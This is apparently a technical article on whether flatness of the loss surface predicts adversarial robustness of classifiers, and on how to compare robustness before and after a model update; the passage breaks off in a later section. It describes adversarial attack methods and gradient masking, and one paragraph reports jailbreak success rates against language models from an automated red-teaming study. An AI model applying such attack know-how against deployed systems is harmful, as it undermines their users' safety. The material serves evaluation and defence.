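Many developers track the sharpness of the loss surface during training, usually as the largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian or as its trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues). Flat solutions, where these measures are small, often do better on new data, and computing the measures doesn't require running an attack. If sharpness also tracked robustness, a developer could skip much of the robustness testing after an update. The two are mathematically linked, but the link holds in only one direction and depends on quantities that an update can change.

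### The link through the first layer

The link comes from Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. Most networks multiply the input by a weight matrix $W_1$ before doing anything else, so the output $f$ depends on the input only through the product $W_1x$. Let $a$ be the gradient of the output with respect to that product. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_1} f = a\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top a$$

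The weight gradient has size $\|a\|\|x\|$. The input gradient has size at most $\|W_1\|\|a\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating $\|a\|$ gives

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

To bring in the Hessian, suppose that the loss is $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. Its Hessian for one example is $\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^\top + (f-y)\nabla^2_\theta f$, and the last term vanishes if the model fits the example exactly. If it fits all $n$ training examples exactly, the trace of the average Hessian $H$ equals the average squared length of the weight gradient, and therefore

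$$\frac1n\sum_i \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

A flat solution thus limits how sensitive the model is to its input, on average. At an exact fit, the input gradient of the loss is zero, so the gap under a small $\ell_2$ attack is about $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|\nabla_x f\|^2$, and the inequality bounds the average gap. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack on an image with 3,072 values, the bound is 3,072 times larger.

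The result needs several assumptions:

- The first operation on the input is a multiplication by weights, and no training input is close to zero, because $\|x\|$ is in the denominator.
- The output is a single number, whereas a classifier usually has one output per class.
- The loss is squared error and the fit is exact. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which no finite set of parameters can bring to zero.
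- The average is over training inputs. To cover nearby points as well, Ma and Ying assume that the weight gradient grows by at most a constant factor when the parameters move a little.
- $\|W_1\|$ is moderate. The inequality remains true if it isn't, but a low trace then guarantees very little.

Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Across many learning rates and batch sizes, the typical size of the weight gradient correlated strongly with that of the input gradient. Large learning rates and small batches made both smaller. Ma and Ying did not test the networks against attacks in these experiments. In the FashionMNIST network, $\|W_1\|$ grew from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps. The bound contains the square of this norm, so the same trace would allow almost five times as much average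 squared sensitivity at the end of training as at the start.

### Equal sharpness with unequal robustness

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) warned in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that curvature in the weights need not be related to robustness in the input. For a general function, the two can be independent. For example, $L = \tfrac12(a\theta^2 + bx^2)$ has sharpness $a$ and input curvature $b$, and either can change without affecting the other.

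Neural networks multiply weights and inputs, so a fairer example is least squares, which Yao and colleagues also use. With one weight and one input, the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$, and its second derivative is $x^2$ with respect to $\theta$ and $\theta^2$ with respect to $x$. Suppose that $x = 1$ and the target $y$ changes from 1 to 3, so retraining moves $\theta$ from 1 to 3. The model fits exactly before and after, and the sharpness, $x^2$, stays at 1. An attacker who can move $x$ by 0.1 could raise the loss to 0.005 before the update and to 0.045 after it, nine times as much. Ma and Ying's inequality holds with equality in both cases, but the increase comes entirely from $\|W_1\|$ because the Hessian stays the same.

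Yao and colleagues did find a correlation between sharpness and robustness, though. They trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, each time to a training loss of 0.001 or less, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.02. The figures below are for test images.

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Largest eigenvalue, parameter Hessian | Size of input gradient | Largest eigenvalue, input Hessian | Accuracy under attack |
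|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7% | 33 | 20.4 | 201 | 30.4% |
| 32 | 76.8% | 45 | 23.6 | 235 | 31.2% |
| 64 | 77.3% | 48 | 21.5 | 195 | 32.6% |
| 512 | 79.3% | 886 | 10.4 | 100 | 12.9% |
| 2048 | 77.3% | 3,769 | 18.1 | 240 | 3.8% |

Over a hundredfold range, the sharper models are much easier to attack. But between batch sizes 16 and 64, accuracy under attack rises slightly even though sharpness rises by almost half. A short update may well change sharpness by no more than that.

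The table also casts doubt on the mechanism. With batch size 512, the input gradient is less than half as large as with batch size 32, yet the model does far worse under attack. If sharpness harmed robustness by making the model more sensitive to its input, the sharper model should have had the larger input gradient. The test is imperfect because Yao and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss, which shrinks when a model is confident, while the inequality concerns the gradient of the output. They suggest instead that large batches make the decision boundaries less stable.

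### Equal functions with unequal sharpness

Sharpness can also change when the model's behaviour doesn't. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights going into a unit by ten and dividing the weights coming out by ten can change the sharpness, but the network still computes exactly the same function.

For example, let the output be $v\max(0, wx)$ with $x = 1$. With an exact fit and squared loss, the trace of the Hessian is $w^2 + v^2$, which is 2 for $w = v = 1$ and 100.01 for $w = 10$, $v = 0.1$. The squared input gradient is 1 in both cases, but Ma and Ying's upper bound on it rises from 2 to about 10,000.

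Ma and Ying answer that ordinary training doesn't produce such lopsided solutions, because gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves the difference between the squared weight norms of neighbouring layers. This reasonably supports comparing sharpness measurements within one run, but not measurements taken before and after a developer rescales or merges layers.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) removes parameter symmetries by treating all settings connected by a symmetry as a single point and measuring the trace on the resulting space. This corrected flatness also bounds the average squared input gradient, again for squared loss and an exact fit. The bound still contains a first-layer norm, taken at one chosen representative of each set of equivalent settings, and an extra constant that relates the corrected gradient to the first-layer gradient. Removing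 symmetries doesn't help with the least-squares example, because it has only one weight and no rescaling to remove.

Miyagawa also proves that if stochastic gradient descent is stable at a solution, meaning that small displacements don't grow on average, the corrected flatness is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. All 11 stable combinations of settings stayed within this limit in a test on a network with 10 hidden units and 25 training examples, but the test did not measure robustness.

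### Confident models are flat even when they are wrong

Cross-entropy classifiers need a separate analysis, which Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, provide. They split the network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a vector $\phi$, and a last layer with weights $w$, which turns $\phi$ into class probabilities $p_j$. They then compute "relative sharpness", the trace of the last layer's Hessian multiplied by the squared size of its weights. For one example it is

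$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\;\sum_i \phi_i^2$$

The middle factor measures how uncertain the model is, and it goes to zero as the probability of one class approaches 1. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so with the same weights and feature length, a model that gives 99.9% to the wrong class can be just as flat as one that gives 99.9% to the right class.

Focusing on the last layer is reasonable for ReLU networks because ReLU units and linear layers add no curvature. Walter and colleagues show that if the last layer's Hessian vanishes at a minimum, the Hessians of all earlier layers vanish too. This argument fails for transformers because attention does add curvature, so the work on refusals in language models uses the Fisher information matrix instead.

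To turn flatness into a guarantee, Walter and colleagues rewrite an input change as a change in the last layer's weights and expand the loss around the trained model. If the feature extractor stretches distances by at most a factor $C$, every feature vector has length at least $r$, and there are $k$ classes and $m$ features, their bound for an input change of length $\delta$ is

$$\text{loss increase} \;\le\; \frac{C^2\delta^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa \;+\; \frac{k\,m\,C^6\,\delta^3}{24\,r^3}$$

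Lower sharpness shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the guaranteed radius stays finite even at zero sharpness. The paper therefore concludes that flatness gives local but not global robustness.

Their experiments vary sharpness by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor $s$. As in logistic regression, this changes the model's confidence but not its decisions, if bias terms are ignored. For a two-class model that gives 90% probability to its preferred class, setting $s = 10$ reduces the uncertainty factor from 0.18 to about $6 \times 10^{-10}$. The squared weights grow only a hundredfold, so relative sharpness falls by a factor of about three million.

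Under a weak $\ell_2$ attack on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, this flattening kept the loss almost constant for longer along the attack path before it rose sharply. The flat stretch was wider for images with lower sharpness at the start, though this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The flat stretch was not wide enough to prevent wrong answers.

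Walter and colleagues next tracked sharpness along a stronger $\ell_\infty$ attack with radius 8/255. Sharpness rose at first, peaked at the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. The finished adversarial examples lay in large flat regions, which they call the "Uncanny Valley", where the model made wrong predictions with high confidence. In a preliminary test, a simple threshold on sharpness distinguished clean images from attacked ones 92% of the time, with lower sharpness indicating an attack. An attacker who knew about the threshold could try to keep sharpness above it.

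Their most useful result for anyone checking an update comes from attacking the rescaled networks at the same radius. Measured robust accuracy rose from 0% at $s = 1$ to 93% at $s = 100$, as high as clean accuracy. Yet the adversarial examples made at $s = 1$ still fooled the rescaled networks every time. Rescaling made the model more confident and its gradients too small for the attack to follow, but it didn't move the vulnerable points. A developer who logged sharpness and ran a standard gradient attack would have seen both measures improve even though robustness had not.

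Sharpness also failed to pick out a model that really was robust. Walter and colleagues trained another ResNet adversarially, and it had flat stretches around its inputs about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's. The trace of its Hessian was 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, so it looked slightly sharper. They attribute this to its lower confidence. Yao and colleagues had found the opposite, smaller eigenvalues after adversarial training, but they used the Hessian for all the weights. (Adversarial weight perturbation, which alters the weights during adversarial training, flattens the *attacked* loss, so its results are not evidence about sharpness on clean data.)

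### Two faults in the sharpness guarantee

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in Walter and colleagues' guarantee. Walter and colleagues drop the first-order term from the expansion of the loss because the model is at a minimum. But training minimises the average loss, so the gradients of the examples average to zero at that minimum, while the gradient of a single example is generally not zero.

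Opazo's counterexample has three training points, all at $x = 1$, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving one of the points with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises that point's loss by 0.00232, but the published bound is 0.000011, more than 210 times too small. The dropped term also matters in real networks. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, Opazo shifted the features of 2,048 test images in the worst direction. In every case, shifts of up to 0.3% of the feature vector's length raised the loss by more than the curvature term allowed.

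A corrected bound is available. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, then a feature change $d$ raises the loss by at most

$$\|d\|\,\|g\| + \tfrac18 D^2\|d\|^2$$

For small changes, the gradient term dominates, and sharpness provides little information about that term. Applying the bound to inputs also requires a limit on how much the feature extractor can stretch distances, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

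The other fault of relative sharpness comes from another symmetry. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the class scores equally, so the probabilities don't change. But relative sharpness contains $\|w\|^2$, so a large enough vector can make it arbitrarily large. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles it on average, compared with weights centred on their mean. Opazo recommends centring the weights before measuring. In five ordinarily trained networks, the uncentred figure was only 10% to 12% too high at the start, and weight decay removed most of the excess during training, so this is a smaller practical problem than confidence.

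### When an input change is equivalent to a weight change

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that for every small input change $\delta$ there is a parameter change $\Delta$ with the same effect on the output, and vice versa. If so, a model whose loss stays low throughout a neighbourhood of its parameters would also have low loss on slightly altered inputs, and flatness could be used to test robustness.

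Let $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ be the matrices of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input and the parameters. To first order, a parameter change $\Delta$ has the same effect on the outputs as an input change $\delta$ if $J_\theta\Delta = J_x\delta$. If $J_\theta$ has full rank, some $\Delta$ satisfies this equation and has length at most $\|\delta\|$ times the largest singular value of $J_x$ divided by the smallest singular value of $J_\theta$. The argument is exact for a model that is linear in its input when the parameters are fixed and linear in its parameters when the input is fixed. It is roughly right for very wide networks whose parameters barely move in training. For other models, it holds only for changes small enough that the outputs stay close to linear. If the smallest singular value of $J_\theta$ is tiny, the argument also requires the loss to stay low over a very large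 parameter neighbourhood, far beyond what the Hessian at one point describes.

For the first layer, Ma and Ying give an exact version that needs no linear approximation. Adding

$$V = \frac{W_1\,\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

to $W_1$ has exactly the same effect on $x$ as adding $\delta$ to the input. On another image $x'$, however, the same $V$ acts like the alteration $\delta$ multiplied by $x\cdot x'/\|x\|^2$. The equivalence therefore holds for one image at a time, while a weight change applies to every image at once.

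An attacker chooses a new alteration for each image, whereas sharpness is normally a property of the average loss. If a weight change raises the loss by 5 on one of 50,000 training images and leaves the others alone, the average rises by only 0.0001. Every image could have its own such harmful weight change, and the average loss would still look flat. A flat average loss is therefore better evidence of robustness to a single alteration used on many images than of robustness to alterations chosen for each image.

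Less sharp models were not consistently more robust in experiments by Yoo and Yoon. The pair trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of data augmentation, which adds modified copies of the training images. PixMix, a method that mixes other pictures into each image, cut one measure of sharpness from 1.01 to 0.37. The error rate fell from 78% to 65% under $\ell_2$ attack but rose from 98.5% to 99.5% under $\ell_\infty$ attack. DeepAugment, which distorts images with another neural network, gave the least sharp model by a different measure, but its error rate under $\ell_2$ attack was 91%, worse than with no augmentation.

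### Curvature in the input

An older line of work used the Hessian with respect to the *input*, which describes the surface that an attacker actually climbs. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, showed that adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduces this curvature. If a correctly classified input has loss $c$ below the threshold for a wrong answer, input gradient $g$ and largest input curvature $\nu$, then under a quadratic approximation the smallest successful $\ell_2$ alteration has length at least

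$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\nu c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Lower curvature raises this minimum if the margin and the gradient stay the same.

A ResNet-18 was then trained with a penalty on the difference between the input gradients at an image and at a nearby point, without using attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the penalty raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Lowering input curvature can therefore improve robustness, so low curvature is not merely a by-product of it.

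In Yao and colleagues' results, by contrast, input curvature didn't track accuracy under attack. One possible reason is that they measured curvature at a single point, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how the gradient changes over a finite distance. In a ReLU network, the Hessian at a single point doesn't capture the kinks that an attacker may cross.

### Checking an update with a sharpness reading

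Sharpness measured before an update can't predict whether the update will help or harm robustness. The parameter Hessian at the starting point is the same whatever the step's direction, but the step's first-order effect on the adversarial gap depends on the mixed second derivative and changes sign when the step is reversed. Comparing sharpness before and after the update avoids this problem, but it relies on a correlation between sharpness and robustness that has clear exceptions.

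A large rise in sharpness is still a good reason to run new attacks soon, given the pattern that Yao and colleagues found. The sharpness measurements before and after the rise should use the same data, loss and architecture, with the last layer's weights centred and no layers rescaled between measurements. The developer should also record $\|W_1\|$, since the least-squares example shows that a change in this norm alone can reduce robustness.

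A fall in sharpness is much weaker evidence. Before taking it as a sign of improved robustness, the developer should compare the two versions' average confidence on clean test images. A rise in confidence may be enough to explain the fall, and it may also have weakened the gradient attack meant as an independent check. In the rescaling experiment, testing the rescaled network on adversarial examples made against the original immediately showed that the apparent improvement was false.

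## Measuring robustness before and after an update

A fair comparison of the old and new versions requires fresh attacks of equal strength on both, because a version that faces a weaker attack will look more robust than it is. Most of the steps below are meant to prevent this.

### The procedure

1. Fix the test inputs. The update must not have trained on them, and the developer must not have used them to choose between candidate updates.
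2. Fix the norm, the radius and the attack budget. The budget includes the number of steps, the number of random restarts and the software.
3. Record which inputs each version classifies correctly without an attack, so that ordinary mistakes don't pass for lost robustness.
4. Attack each version afresh. An input counts as robust only if the model gets it right and every restart fails. Re-running stored adversarial examples is a useful extra check but can't replace this step.
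5. Pair the results input by input. Each input is robust in both versions, vulnerable in both, newly vulnerable or newly protected.
6. Attack the old version again with different random starts. Some inputs may give a different result although the model is the same, and their number shows how many apparent regressions chance in the attack can produce.
7. If the conclusion concerns a method of updating and not just one finished model, repeat the update with several training seeds, which fix the random choices made in training.
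8. Report the change in robust accuracy with its uncertainty, and the number of newly vulnerable inputs.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a modest version of steps 4 and 7 on small clothing-image classifiers. It ran attacks with 20 steps and three restarts, kept the worst result for each image, and used three training seeds.

Software is on the list because two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best combined result of all the tested attacks. On CIFAR-10, one library's implementation of an improved projected gradient descent attack scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. A developer who changed libraries between the two tests could mistake this difference for an effect of the update.

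A change in measured robustness is hard to attribute to an update if the attack also changed. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used one language model to write attack prompts against others. With the same harmful requests and panel of judges, the attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model, so part of the rise may come from the attacker. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would separate the attacker's effect from the update's.

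### One radius, a curve or the smallest perturbation

Robust accuracy at one radius is the simplest measure, and it works well when the developer knows how much an attacker could change the input. But a badly chosen radius can hide the update's effect. At 8/255, an ordinary image classifier may have a robust accuracy of 0% before and after the update, so the measure can't show a decline. A smaller radius, such as the 1/255 that Li and colleagues used, is more informative for such a model.

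The effect of an update can also depend on the radius. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, a benign step raised the worst-case margin at radius 0.1 and lowered it at radius 0.2. To catch such reversals, a developer can plot robust accuracy against the radius. If $d_i$ is the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify input $i$, with $d_i = 0$ for an input it already gets wrong, the curve over $n$ inputs is

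$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac1n \sum_i \mathbb{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for 30 published robust classifiers. Rankings changed with the radius. Under $\ell_2$ attack, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places within the tested range of radii. Rankings also changed with the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under $\ell_\infty$ attack was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

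Minimum-norm attacks search for $d_i$ directly, so one run per input gives the whole curve. Because they give a distance instead of a yes or no, they can also reveal an input that has moved closer to the decision boundary but is still farther from it than the chosen radius. The area under the curve is the average of the $d_i$. This average can hide a crossing between the curves from before and after the update, so it should accompany them. Every $d_i$ from a real attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might find a smaller perturbation.

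This bound lets a developer reject some candidate models after a shorter attack. Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking the candidate with 4,000 queries per image (forward and backward passes through the network) and comparing its curve with the old model's curve at 12,000 queries. If the candidate's curve is already lower everywhere, further queries can only lower it more, so the developer can reject it. The developer can't approve a candidate this way, because it might look better only because the attack on it was shorter. Even a rejection assumes that the longer attack came about as close to the worst case on the old model as the shorter attack did on the candidate.

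### A smaller gradient without a more distant boundary

Measuring the input gradient is much cheaper than running an attack, so it is tempting to use a smaller gradient as evidence of robustness. For logistic regression, the loss gradient has length $\sigma(-m)\|w\|_2$, where $m$ is the margin, while the distance to the decision boundary is $m/\|w\|_2$. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes the gradient but not the distance:

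| Weights multiplied by | Margin | Length of loss gradient | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 2 |
| 100 | 200 | $1 \times 10^{-85}$ | 2 |

An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient can still work when the final scores are multiplied by ten, because the signs stay the same. At a factor of 100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing the margin by the length of the *margin's* gradient gives 2 in every row. In a deep network this ratio is only a first-order estimate of the distance, but rescaling the final scores doesn't change it.

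*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* measured the effect in a film-review classifier, making the model overconfident by dividing its class scores by a small number called the temperature. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which class scores highest. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under an attack that swaps words, and from 20.1% to 65.6% under one that alters characters.

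Training can produce the same false appearance of robustness by accident. When they applied the adversarial training method of Latorre and colleagues to text, accuracy under the word-swapping attack rose to 56.5%, but the model became almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, which they traced to a step that normalises the gradients during training. Restoring ordinary confidence before the attack removed most of the apparent gains, and they recommend adjusting the temperature in every robustness evaluation. This takes very little work after a benign update, which may well have raised the model's confidence.

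### Gradient masking

Overconfidence is one cause of gradient masking, which *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines as an intended or unintended loss of usefulness in the model's gradients. Gradient-based attacks then fail more often, although adversarial examples often still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) describes three forms. Gradients can be missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical error, they can vary randomly between runs, or they can vanish or explode. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year relied on such gradients.

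An update can introduce gradient masking even when no one has added a defence. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, 2020) cites evidence that networks with binary weights mask gradients more than full-precision ones, so if a model seems more robust after compression, masking may be the reason.

Several results suggest masking. The list combines checks from the 2021 paper on differential privacy and *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020):

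- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack that uses no gradients, or examples made on another model, beats a gradient attack on the model itself.
- More steps or a larger radius don't raise the success rate, even though it is still well below 100%.
- Some inputs survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that masking is absent. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give an example of masking that a widely used checklist of five such signs misses. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler failure, in which one term of the attacker's loss dominates the gradient and sends the search in a poor direction.

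Weak attacks can give a misleading measure of robustness even when there is no gradient masking in the final test. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against single-step attacks suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks.

Developers sometimes inspect how the loss rises during an attack. This can show whether the attack has converged, but Durgule found that it reveals little about the model's robustness. Two sets of networks, adversarially trained at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.1 and 0.2, had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of attack steps before a model's first mistake distinguished the two sets better.

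### Attack ensembles and adaptive attacks

An ensemble runs several different attacks and counts an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It has four parts:

- projected gradient descent on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with automatic step sizes;
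- the same search on a loss that divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all scores by ten has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation;
- Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of these attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well. Even attacks with similar overall success rates often succeeded on different inputs, so combining them lowered the measured robustness further. The attacks use the same settings for every model, which suits a before-and-after comparison because nobody can tune them more carefully for one version.

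AutoAttack is still a good default for $\ell_\infty$ attacks at standard radii. On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing, it reduced robust accuracy by 0.2 points more on average than their 12,000-query ensemble. Under $\ell_2$, their ensemble was stronger by 1.5 points on average, and for one ImageNet model it cut robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Developers often want to detect changes of one or two points, so they need to use the same ensemble before and after an update. Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensemble, which contains only gradient-based attacks, doesn't faithfully evaluate models that mask gradients.

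A fixed ensemble of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to one system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the system works and designs the attack around it. If an update adds an input filter, for example, the attack must get past the filter and fool the model at the same time. Serban adds that an evaluation should include the resources an attacker needs to succeed. For an update that changes only the weights, adapting the attack mostly means correcting for confidence, trying other losses and checking that more attack steps no longer help.

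Current guidance still follows *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. For instance, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites its advice to use adaptive and diverse attacks and to verify that they have converged, then runs AutoAttack at several $\ell_\infty$ radii on 1,024 images. Adaptive attacks have traditionally required expert work on each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this work by having them produce 1,000 altered images for each defence in a collection of published ones. Whoever writes the attack, the evaluator can check that each image stays within the radius and that the defended model misclassifies it.

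### A paired example

Suppose that a developer attacks both versions on 1,000 inputs and gets these results:

| | New version robust | New version vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version robust | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| Old version vulnerable | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Suppose an update raises a model's robust accuracy from 50% to 52% on a test set of 1,000 inputs, with 60 inputs gaining protection and 40 losing it. The 40 losses are 4% of the test set and 8% of the inputs that the old version protected, so the denominator should be specified. The same two-point gain could have come from 20 newly protected inputs and no newly vulnerable ones.

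McNemar's test checks whether the average really changed. It leaves out the 900 inputs with the same result in both versions and uses only the other 100. If the update made no difference on average, each of these was equally likely to change in either direction, so the number of newly protected inputs would average 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would then occur about 5.7% of the time, so the result just misses the conventional 5% threshold.

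With $b$ newly vulnerable and $c$ newly protected inputs out of $n$, the standard error of the change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 1.0 percentage point, which gives an approximate 95% interval from 0.04 to 3.96 points. This interval barely excludes zero, while the exact test barely fails to reject it, because the interval is an approximation. Treating the two accuracies as independent rather than paired would give a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval from −2.4 to 6.4. With 4,000 inputs and the same proportions, the paired interval would narrow to about 1 to 3 points, clearly above zero.

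To estimate how many of the 40 regressions are real, the developer can attack the old version twice and count the inputs that look newly vulnerable the second time. If there are 5, most of the 40 are probably real. If there are 35, the attack is too unreliable to reveal much about individual inputs, and the developer should add restarts or stronger attacks.

This calculation compares two finished models, which is enough for deciding whether to release one of them, but it doesn't cover variation between training runs. To judge a method of updating, the developer has to treat each run as one observation. Suppose three runs change robust accuracy by +2.0, +0.5 and −1.0 points. The average change is +0.5 points, but with only three runs the 95% interval is about −3.2 to +4.2. Testing more inputs in each run would do little to narrow the interval.

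### Inputs that lose protection

In the comparison of seven robust classifiers from the opening section, Angioni and colleagues generated new adversarial examples for each model from 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using 50 steps of automatic projected gradient descent at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. They ran only this attack, so it may have missed adversarial examples against the old model for some of the 2% to 6% of inputs that seemed to lose protection.

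In their most striking case, the error rate under attack fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The published rates imply that 126 images became vulnerable and 144 became protected. By the paired test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that the replacement was more robust. Other replacements clearly improved robustness. In one, the error rate fell from 44.15% to 36.70%, with 214 images gaining protection and 65 losing it.

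Positive-congruent training reduces regressions on *clean* inputs. It fine-tunes the new model with a penalty for moving its class scores away from the old model's, weighted more heavily on examples that the old model got right. In one replacement, this cut the share of clean images that only the new model got wrong from 3.27% to 1.12%, and clean error from 12.89% to 5.35%. But error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%, which a developer who monitored only clean regressions would have missed.

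Robustness-congruent adversarial training, the method that Angioni and colleagues propose, applies the idea to attacked inputs. It starts from the more robust replacement model, called the source, and minimises

$$\gamma\, L(f(x'), y) + \alpha\, D(f(x'), f_{\text{src}}(x')) + \beta\, \mathbb{1}[\text{old model correct at } x']\, D(f(x'), f_{\text{old}}(x'))$$

Here $x'$ is a training input attacked to make the whole expression large, and $D$ is half the squared distance between two models' class scores. The first term is adversarial training, the $\alpha$ term keeps the model close to the source, and the $\beta$ term keeps it close to the old model wherever the old model answers correctly. The three weights sum to 1. Angioni and colleagues chose them to minimise clean and robustness regressions together on 10,000 images held out from the training data.

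They tested it on ten replacements where the new model was better on both clean and attacked images. The table gives average changes in percentage points, compared with simply installing the new model. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean error | Clean regressions | Error under attack | Robustness regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
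| The same, with adversarial training | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Robustness-congruent adversarial training | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The new method mainly improves clean accuracy, with almost no loss of robustness. It does little to reduce robustness regressions, the problem that motivated it. The reduction of 0.18 points amounts to fewer than four of the 2,000 images, and regressions fell in seven of the ten replacements but rose in the other three. One possible reason is that the $\beta$ term uses the old model's prediction only at the single point $x'$. The old model can be correct there and still be vulnerable elsewhere within the radius, so the penalty doesn't target exactly the inputs on which the old model was robust.

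Later work has mostly dealt with related problems. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) found that updated detectors missed up to 3% to 6% of malware even though the previous version had caught it. Adding positive-congruent training cut this by up to half. They measured regressions on unaltered files, and given what the same penalty did to robust image classifiers, a detector updated this way needs to be tested separately under attack. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also concerns clean accuracy. It studies models that learn additional classes, which shrinks the margins between existing classes.

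Two other papers present methods for preserving robustness itself during updates. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues show in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) that fine-tuning a model against a new kind of attack weakens it against earlier kinds. They reduced this weakening by penalising how far attacks move the class scores, and tested the method on more than 100 combinations of attacks. Cho, Lee and Kim found in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (2025) that when a robust model learns something new, its loss function stops being flat around its inputs. They propose a training method that preserves this flatness.

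## Whether old adversarial examples still work after an update

A developer who attacked an earlier version of a model usually still has the adversarial examples. Running one of them through the new version takes a single forward pass, whereas a fresh attack can take thousands of passes per input, so re-running the old examples is a quick way to find weaknesses that remain after the update. But if the old examples fail, that is only weak evidence that the model became safer.

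### Stored and fresh attacks compared

Suppose that someone found the alteration $\delta_{\text{old}}$ against the old parameters $\theta$, and that an update has since changed them to $\theta'$. If $\delta_{\text{old}}$ lies within the attack radius, a new attacker can use it too, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta', x+\delta, y) \;\ge\; L(\theta', x+\delta_{\text{old}}, y)$$

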